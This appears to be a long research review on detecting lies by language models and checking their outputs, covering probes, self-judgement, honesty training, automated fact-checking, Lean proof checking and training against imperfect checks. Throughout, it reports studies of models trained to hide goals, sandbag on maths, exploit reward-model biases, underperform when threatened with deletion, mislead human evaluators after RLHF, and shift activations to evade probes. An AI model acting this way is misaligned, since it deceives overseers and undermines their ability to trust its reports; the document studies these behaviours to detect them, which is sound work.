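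Even careful labels of whether a model lied are uncertain. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's research blog. In one setting, a chess-playing model was threatened with deletion if its rating rose above 1,200, and it chose a worse move than it had without the threat. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with the correct answers in view, about 25% of them changed. In a test of whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote it, 46% of the labels changed.

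Many of the original labels had counted any switch to the user's opinion as a lie. But a hint can also change an uncertain model's answer at random, so unstable guesses were labeled as lies. GPT-5's verdicts weren't fully reliable either. They matched a human annotator's on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie, with only five or ten examples of each type.

It is even harder to tell whether a model is lying when it is playing a role. In one example, a model playing a drug company's spokesperson blames a recall on a packaging defect, though its instructions mention possible contamination. The model may be lying, or the role may have changed what it treats as true.

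Cooney and colleagues point out that this approach is partly circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method has already exposed.

### Asking, judging, probing and encouraging honesty

The most direct way to detect a lie is to ask the model whether it lied. A user can also paste the conversation into a new prompt and ask the same model or another one whether the assistant said anything false. A third method uses probes to look for signs of lying in the model's activations. A fourth is to make the model more honest, through instructions or further training, and then ask it again whether it lied or have it judge the pasted conversation.

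Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared these methods in five settings. They did not let the methods use labels from those settings, because people lack such labels for the questions where honesty matters most. In two settings, an ordinary Claude model lied under pressure. For example, it answered multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user mentioned a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's wifi password. The other three settings used models trained to hide something. One model did well at maths only when the prompt contained a password. Another followed instructions written in a simple cipher and denied knowing about them. The third had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

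With no intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Training them on unrelated examples of honesty, such as a car-advice assistant admitting that it had played down a brake problem, raised this to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Results varied widely between models. The model with the hidden goal was honest 36% of the time with training and only 10% with prompting.

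When the model judged its own quoted replies, it detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82. Using the honesty-trained model as the judge raised this to 0.88. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations to encourage honesty, reached only 0.54. Wang and colleagues tried truth probes in two settings and dropped them after poor results, so the study is weak evidence about what better probes could do.

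A model trained to lie can still identify its own lies. The training taught these models to give false answers in particular situations, but not to defend those answers when someone quoted them in a separate prompt. Wang and colleagues made little effort to build a model that lies consistently across situations, and such a model would presumably be harder to catch.

The researchers also weren't sure that all the false answers were lies, since the password-dependent model, for instance, might have believed some of its wrong solutions. When they had it write the user's next message, it labeled wrong solutions as wrong 77% of the time, but it also labeled correct solutions as wrong 40% of the time.

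### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

To improve on simple questions, Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to detect their own lies, using half of the types of lie for training and the rest for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the same models without training. Longer training and more varied examples didn't close the gap.

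Prompting alone gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, it gave 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording. Model size therefore accounts for much of the difference. The researchers also tried training the larger model, but its scores were already too high to show whether training helped.

Qwen3-235B could have scored near-perfectly without inspecting its own beliefs. A large model has enough knowledge to recognise many false statements whoever makes them, and some settings included an explicit instruction to lie. Models of every size also did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "did you lie?", which suggests that reading the conversation helped more than introspection did.

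Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure on new types of lie. First, a model may not have access to the reason for its own answer. In one setting, a star marked the correct answer in each example, and the model then chose a wrong answer because it was starred. It gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star, but it may have been unable to detect the star's influence. Second, other supposed lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with whatever the user suggests. Third, in role-play, the model's belief may have changed along with the context.

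In all three cases, a trained detector could score well by learning what a particular setting looks like, and the results fit this explanation. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, and both settings involve a claimed lack of ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly reports that the detectors tested on Liars' Bench often failed on new types of lie, particularly when the conversation itself contained no sign of the lie.

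### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models tell on instruction with lies that training has instilled. For the first kind, they prompted 31 models to lie about trivia questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four of their detectors worked better on more capable models.

For the second kind, they trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or goal and to deny it, like the earlier model that secretly "knew" the user was female. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. To check that the belief affected the models' behaviour beyond the training examples, they gave some of the models new tasks that depended on it indirectly. The models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

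Three of the detectors didn't use the written reasoning. The first was a probe trained on text that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive. The second probed the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" The third used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, checking them for a pattern. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

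| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but the first has a balanced accuracy close to guessing. It often gave lies higher scores than honest replies, but its cut-off, chosen on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place to separate them. A small error in setting the cut-off can also make a detector look much better than it is. Earlier researchers reported that such a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

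A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the model's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues, who did not select lies this way, found that showing a judge the reasoning raised its AUROC by only about 0.02 on average.

### What the probes had learned

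Prompted lies are flawed training data because the false replies usually follow one instruction and the honest replies another, so a probe can succeed by recognising the instruction rather than the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The study counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its usual assistant role, even if it fitted the character.

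With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction to play the character, the "did you lie?" probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it tended to rank true answers as more likely to be lies than false ones.

Most earlier probes had apparently learned to detect whether a reply followed instructions rather than whether it was true. In a simple arithmetic test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the probes did worse than chance on questions like this, and the exception failed other tests.

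Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the characters' statements when right and wrong answers followed the same instruction. It also scored perfectly on the tests of specific distractions, but the researchers had designed its training data to remove those distractions, and they expect that others remain.

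### More favourable results with broader training

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on a much wider range of lies. Their dataset contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the falsehood contradicts either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so labelling doesn't require finding out what a particular model believes. They then tested whether the probes also worked on lies that nobody could identify from the text.

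One test used seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something. The two studies got very different results on these models, but their methods also differed in several ways.

| | "Did you lie?" probe | FIBS probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 varied conversations |
| Part of the network | One layer, at one answer | Six layers, across the last exchange |
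| Text it reads | The reply to "did you lie?" | The denial itself, with the written reasoning |
| Honest comparison | Answers about other topics, such as the user's age | True denials of goals the model didn't have |
| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Cooney and colleagues also averaged over two versions of the base model, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. To separate these influences, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple one-layer probes on their own data. These had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The larger probe therefore explains a little under half of the improvement when compared with the best one-layer probe, and possibly all of it when compared with the worst. The researchers didn't separate the effects of the remaining differences.

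The median was 0.91 without the written reasoning and with an eighth model added. Asking "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" worked just as well. A user who can see those probabilities may therefore not need a probe to detect this kind of lie, even if the model answers "Yes".

For the eighth model, the probe's results depended on the model's instructions. When the instructions said that the user was a business customer, the model steered users who asked about computer chips towards renting from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials with 2% false alarms. When the instructions said that the user was on a free plan, the model had no such goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The probe seemed to follow whatever belief was active. An auditor who asked about Bird Labs only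 as a free user would learn nothing about how the model treats businesses.

The model that underperformed at maths was the hardest to catch, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming, perhaps because the hidden goal was not active until then.

### Falsehoods nobody built for an experiment

Researchers created or provoked nearly all the lies above. Some Chinese models are a more natural case, because their developers trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, which suggests that they knew the facts.

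The results of honesty training make it unlikely that occasional correct answers are lucky guesses. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model originally revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73%. The training examples didn't contain those facts, so the model must already have known them.

Casademunt and colleagues then tested whether the models could detect their own falsehoods. When a prompt presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't have the same censorship. Someone with access only to a censored model could therefore use it to check its own answers. Asking for a confession was less reliable. After truthful answers, the larger model confessed to more falsehoods than it had flagged when judging those answers as another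 model's work. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated facts were nearly as accurate as self-judgement for the smaller model and somewhat less accurate for the larger one, but they needed less compute to run.

These scores exclude answers that were partly true or hard to classify. The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, although another model checked them. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the questions with newer models, and their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest. But they tested only answers that a judge model considered clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. In ordinary use, most answers would be of the kind they left out.

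No technique made the models fully truthful. Some of the best ones may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. For example, filling the prompt with ordinary conversations also made the answers more truthful.

### Honest mistakes

Most of these tests exclude honest mistakes. Cooney and colleagues used only trivia questions that the model could answer, and von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the assistant normally got wrong. A high score on the remaining questions is no evidence that a detector can find mistakes the model believes.

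In practice, a detector model that looks for false statements can catch mistakes as well as lies. Wang and colleagues' judges flagged about 5% of replies to ordinary questions, and some of those replies contained genuine errors. A model can sometimes recognise an error on a second reading, but not a mistake it makes consistently.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 60 are wrong, and only 3 of those 60 contradict what the model believes. A perfect lie detector would flag those 3 and pass the other 57, which would include mistaken beliefs and guesses on questions where the model had no belief.

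## Can documents, code and proof checkers replace the expert?

A model can pass every check on its consistency and honesty and still hold mistaken beliefs, so catching such errors takes evidence from outside the model. Other models can provide evidence, but they often make the same mistake. Documents written by people are usually more independent. For some questions, a computer can also test an answer directly by running a program or checking a proof.

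### From a paragraph to a score

Automated fact-checking usually splits a text into small claims and looks each one up. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had a language model break biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A program then retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and a model judged whether they supported each fact. The score is the share of facts that were supported. Splitting matters because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of sentences did in biographies written by ChatGPT at the time.

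Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The rewriting is necessary because nobody can check a claim like "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", an example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), without knowing which film it means.

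Suppose a model writes this about an invented director: "Nora Vance directed *Low Tide* with her brother Paul. It won the Grand Prize at Lisbon. Vance later made the first colour film shot in Iceland. Vance taught in Oslo until 2003." The passage is accurate except that Paul was only the cameraman and Vance started teaching there in 2003.

| Step | What should happen | Example of an error | Result |
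|---|---|---|---|
| Split the text | The first sentence becomes two claims, one about each sibling | The sentence stays whole, and a page naming Nora as director seems to support all of it | A false claim passes |
| Make each claim stand alone | "It" becomes "*Low Tide*" | "It" stays, so the search can't find the right film | A true claim fails |
| Search | The program finds a report on the Icelandic film | The search misses the only report, in an Icelandic newspaper | A true claim fails |
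| Judge the evidence | The model notices that Vance started in 2003 | The page mentions Vance, Oslo and 2003, and the model accepts that as support | A false claim passes |

The last step is to calculate the score. Without errors, three of five claims are supported, which gives 60%. With all four errors, the program counts two of four claims as supported, which gives 50%. The score is only 10 points off, although every verdict is wrong.

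An accurate average score is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right. The automatic version of FActScore estimated models' overall scores with an error of less than 2%. But when Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 facts, FActScore's verdicts matched the majority's only 70% of the time, and SAFE's matched 84% of the time. FActScore checked only the Wikipedia page of the person in the biography, so it could miss facts recorded elsewhere, such as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, who is named on the film's page but not on Lanny Flaherty's. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which checks Wikipedia first and then makes a single Google search, reached 89%. SAFE makes five searches per claim by default, and the extra ones often returned duplicates or distracting results.

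Splitting a text seems to cause few serious errors in itself. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 segments, mostly minor ones such as slight changes of meaning. But *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the error in the table's first row as recurring, and *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting too finely can remove context a claim needs.

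A bad text can also get a high score. FActScore counts all facts equally and ignores omissions, so a biography of a convicted fraudster that mentions only their schools could score 100%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, adds that a claim can be logically sound and still lead readers to a false conclusion.

### What SAFE showed about experts

SAFE became known for apparently outperforming people. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If that sample was typical, SAFE was wrong on at least 7% of all the facts and the crowd workers on at least 21%. These are minimums because they exclude any mistakes that SAFE and the workers shared.

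The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to the study's word "superhuman", saying it might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. An earlier study, *Style Over Substance* (2023), suggests that crowd workers are a weak standard for comparison. They rated short answers with several major factual errors almost as highly for accuracy as correct ones, while experts were good at spotting the errors. SAFE's result shows that a program can look up simple facts better than crowd workers, at about a twentieth of the cost, but it provides no evidence about claims that require an expert.

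### Checking long research reports

*DeepFact* tested such claims, taken from reports by deep research systems, which are AI agents that search the web and write long documents with sources. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports on questions from their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The 60.8% accuracy mentioned earlier is the specialists' score on these hidden claims.

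Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained an error the researchers had planted, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 claims had no planted error, so at least 33 of the specialists' roughly 56 mistakes must have been planted errors they missed. The result therefore shows how easily specialists miss a subtle error, but it is weaker evidence of how accurately they would judge an ordinary report, where most claims are true.

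The researchers then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI agent checks the same claims and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the recorded label. The specialist compares the two cases and changes the label if the agent's is stronger. The researchers score the agent only after this review. The specialists went through three such audits after their unaided round, mostly with stronger agents each time, and the labels' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

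The gain in the first audit came from the 22.4% of hidden claims where the specialist was wrong, the agent was right, and the specialist switched to the correct verdict. On another 13.3%, specialists rightly kept their verdict when the agent was wrong, and on 2.8% they gave up a correct verdict for the agent's wrong one. The audit corrected nothing on the 11.2% where both were wrong, just as voting and debate miss mistakes that everyone shares.

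A reader without a specialist would need an agent to do the auditing too. Huang and colleagues tried this with three agents, and in every pairing the verdicts after auditing were more accurate than the audited agent's own. It made little difference whether the stronger agent did the auditing or was audited, which suggests that finding the evidence is harder than choosing between two cases once both have been presented.

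DeepFact-Eval, the agent in the later audits, works more like a person reviewing the literature than SAFE does. It reads the whole report to understand a claim, plans several different searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks detailed questions about each document, because a summary can leave out a technical distinction that the claim depends on. If the evidence is insufficient, it searches again before giving a verdict with its reasons.

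DeepFact-Eval agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of 621 claims with GPT-4.1, and on 87.2% with GPT-5. SAFE with GPT-4.1 agreed on 55.9%, slightly worse than accepting every claim, which would have scored about 60%. SAFE relies on the short extracts in search results, and tends to reject a claim when they don't contain the answer. It recognised only 41% of the supported claims. However, the comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, because specialists had revised the labels partly in response to its arguments. Thorough checking costs $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but also lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

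*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that searches for evidence on a report's statements, whether or not the report cites a source. It divides the report into sections, picks out statements with checkable details such as numbers, dates and names, and labels each one right, wrong or unknown. In reports that nine commercial systems wrote in 2025, the share of statements labelled right ranged from 59% to 82% by system. Most of the others were labelled unknown. An average report from Perplexity, which had the lowest share, contained 36 right statements, 9 wrong ones and 16 unknown ones.

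Human experts agreed with this checker on 73% of 80 statements. When an expert assisted by GPT-5.2 reviewed 20 disagreements, the expert agreed with the checker on 70% of them. But the checker ran on GPT-5-mini, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.2, so the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

### When documents are not enough

A real citation may not support the claim it accompanies. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare claims with their cited sources in reports from four systems. The source fully supported the claim in only 55% to 71% of cases, depending on the system. A source that supports a claim may still be out of date or disputed, so *DeepFact* and *DeepResearchEval* search beyond a report's references.

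The search may also fail to find the right page. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which web search improved models' fact-checking inconsistently. Giving the models summaries of relevant articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact helped much more, but this works only for claims that human fact-checkers have already examined.

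Sources can be wrong too. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that people had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia and traced one to a mistake in Wikipedia itself. A table correctly listed one directing award for the film *Kick*, while the text mentioned several.

Pages written by models make it harder to notice when sources aren't independent. Suppose a model wrongly says that cakes bake at 450°F, people publish its recipes, and a checker later finds three of them. The recipes look like three separate sources, but they all repeat one model's error.

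Some questions have no published answer. Huang and colleagues compare their agent to a literature reviewer who can't run new experiments, and so can't settle a question when the literature has no answer or conflicting answers. Related documents can also mislead. Two agents got a wrong number for the black string problem because a paper misled them, and a fact-checker that found the same paper might count it as support for that number.

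### Running the answer

A computer can check some claims, such as arithmetical ones, without finding the answer in print. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which takes figures from companies' official filings and passes the claim to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

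People who can't read a computer program can still run it against tests. A test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected one. If a model has written a program to sort numbers, a test might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. A failure shows that either the program or the test is wrong, but a pass shows only that the program gave the expected output for that input. A program that drops repeated numbers would pass this test but turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

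For harder tasks, someone has to work out the expected outputs. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. One way to avoid this is to test a property of the output. For example, a sorted list must be in order and must contain every number as many times as the original did. A computer can check this on thousands of random lists without anyone knowing the correct outputs. But whoever writes the property must include the requirement about how many times each number appears, or a program that drops duplicates will pass.

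A mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input, but only for the properties that someone wrote down. A commenter on Hacker News summarises a case in which a programmer found two bugs in software that came with such proofs. One involved a requirement that nobody had specified, and the other was in underlying software that the proofs assumed was correct.

### Why a checked proof needs no trust in its author

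Proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics. Lean, the best known, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and derive 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or results it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Because the kernel uses only the proof, the author's reputation, honesty and confidence make no difference.

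Proof checking protects against mistakes that a model makes consistently. A model may assert a false statement and judge it true every time, but it can't write a valid proof of it. A failed proof attempt is much less informative, since the statement may be true but hard to prove.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups behind Lean and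 its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in one day.

An author can cheat a proof checker by leaving a gap in the proof with a placeholder, which Lean calls "sorry", or by adding the desired conclusion as an extra axiom. Programs can search for both. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

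The kernel also has to be sound. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The groups checking the Riemann proof therefore had good reason to run it through several checkers written in different languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

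### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. If the file stated that every zero with a real part of 1/2 has a real part of 1/2, Lean would accept a one-line proof. Someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

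For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had done most of this work in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, written before anyone had a proof. According to unwire.hk, two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version exactly. Experts therefore had to understand a short statement and the definitions behind it, and the computer could check the 17 million lines. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends short "challenge files" for other problems, so that everyone can see exactly what a proof must establish.

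Even when a formal statement is correct, a reader who knows only that a computer checked the proof can easily assume the theorem covers more than it does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-found proof, checked in Lean, that the standard equations of fluid motion can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time. The theorem concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. That settles the prize problem, because two of its four official versions allow such a force, but it leaves open what happens without one.

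Most statements don't have a trusted formal version, so models often write the translation as well as the proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the risk of mistranslation with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the set of all numbers from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. The theorem means that there is a single point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y.

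One mistranslation leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty. The statement is then false, so nobody could prove it and someone would probably notice the mistake. Another reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself, so Lean would accept the proof. A translation that is too easy to prove is therefore more dangerous than a false one. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) documents cruder mistranslations that Lean also accepted, such as a definition of "congruent number" that was just the word "True", and a two-way equivalence translated in only one direction.

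*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations go wrong. Its agents, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, translated 20 research papers on mathematical optimization into Lean and completed all the proofs without placeholders. Four experts, two to a paper, then compared the translations with the originals and judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) to be faithful. Lean had also accepted the 21 unfaithful ones. Thirteen papers had no unfaithful items, but a quarter of the items in the worst paper were unfaithful.

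The system included an agent that compared each translation with the original and sent back any that didn't match. But other agents could add assumptions later if they repeatedly failed to find a proof. The experts allowed this when the original paper had relied on the same assumption without stating it. In one case they rejected, the agents had assumed key facts they were supposed to prove. The 95.7% also comes from a single branch of mathematics, for which the researchers had first built a library of supporting results, so it may not hold elsewhere.

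Automatic tests of whether a translation preserves the original meaning could reduce the need for experts, but *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) points out that they can reject correct translations and accept wrong ones. A program can try to prove that a translation is equivalent to a trusted one, but this requires a trusted version and can reject a correct translation that is formulated differently. A program can also check whether later theorems that rely on the translation still work, but a wrong translation can pass this check.

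Checking by hand is slow even for specialists. To build the benchmark in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four people with graduate-level expertise in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months marking which parts of formal and informal texts matched. After a second specialist reviewed each item, the final version overlapped only 81.9% with the first specialist's work.

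## Does a check still work once models are trained against it?

Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter how many times a model tries. Most other checks accept some wrong answers, and this matters more when developers use a check's score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training with an imperfect check therefore reinforces any answer that scores well, whether or not it is true. The same applies to peer prediction and debate when developers use their scores as rewards.

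A check can catch fewer false answers after a model is trained against it than it did in earlier tests, because training makes the answers that pass more common. Suppose a model writes 1,000 false answers, and a check catches 91% of the 990 ordinary ones but only 20% of the 10 that share some unusual feature. Overall, it catches about 90%. If training spreads the unusual feature to nine-tenths of the false answers, the same check catches only about 27% of them.

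### Training on people's approval

Human judgement is an imperfect check too, and developers have trained models on it for years. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects errors, using 7-billion-parameter models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and could see the passage. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

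Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the passage task and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

When the researchers rewarded correct outputs directly, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem. They also tried a probing method that had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on these unintended errors. The evaluators worked under tight time limits, though, and more time might have helped them.

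### Votes and documents as rewards

A developer without labels can instead reward a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes a model towards always giving its most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that the majority answer never changed over 200 rounds of training in a test with 1,024 samples per vote.

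These rewards often help early in training. But *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that with prolonged training, accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. Wrong votes don't always do this much harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when votes can replace verified answers as a reward. This depends on whether errors in the votes push training in a common direction.

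Documents provide better evidence, but rewarding a model for passing a document-based check can also go wrong. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a program that splits answers into claims and looks them up on the web. The last column below shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| What the reward included | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
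|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share of claims supported, and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row has the best factual scores and the least popular answers because it padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for overall quality and relevance largely solved this. However, Chen and colleagues had no human reviewers and measured factual accuracy with a slower version of the same checker, so some of the gains could reflect the checker's quirks.

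### Features as Rewards

Looking up every claim is also expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to score the first 300 steps of their training would have cost about $344,000. They used probes on a model's activations instead, for about $3,800. The model was Gemma-3-12B, and Gemini with web search supplied labels for training the probes. The system works in three stages:

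1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

The system kept using the probes after training. For each flagged claim, Gemma wrote 32 possible responses. The system took a majority vote on whether to retract or correct the claim, then inserted the highest-scoring response of the winning type into the answer. This "best-of-32" version produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The researchers divided the reduction into three parts.

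| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in its ordinary answers | 10 |
| Inserted corrections and retractions improve the text that follows | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual errors | 13 |

Using the trained model without the probes would therefore give a reduction of about 10%. The largest part of the total reduction comes from inserting responses into the text, and much of that part doesn't require the training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary by the researchers' employer, reports that inserting the untrained model's responses already gave a 24.9% reduction of this kind. The 13 points include retractions, which warn readers about a claim but don't correct it. The monitoring probes missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the system mishandled 42% of those it caught.

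The trained model's ordinary answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve simply by avoiding claims. However, inserting responses lowered the average to 59.1. The model's scores on most standard tests hardly changed.

#### What a frozen copy can and can't prevent

During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processed each proposed correction or retraction, and probes on the copy's activations set the reward. The model being trained could therefore earn a higher reward only by writing different words, not by changing its own activations. Such changes are a real risk when the probe reads the activations of the model being trained. When Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised a model using a probe on its current activations, those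 activations often shifted in ways that made the probe less accurate.

The reward probes in *Features as Rewards* worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's, which is encouraging for developers who want to keep using a probe after training with it. But Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change this.

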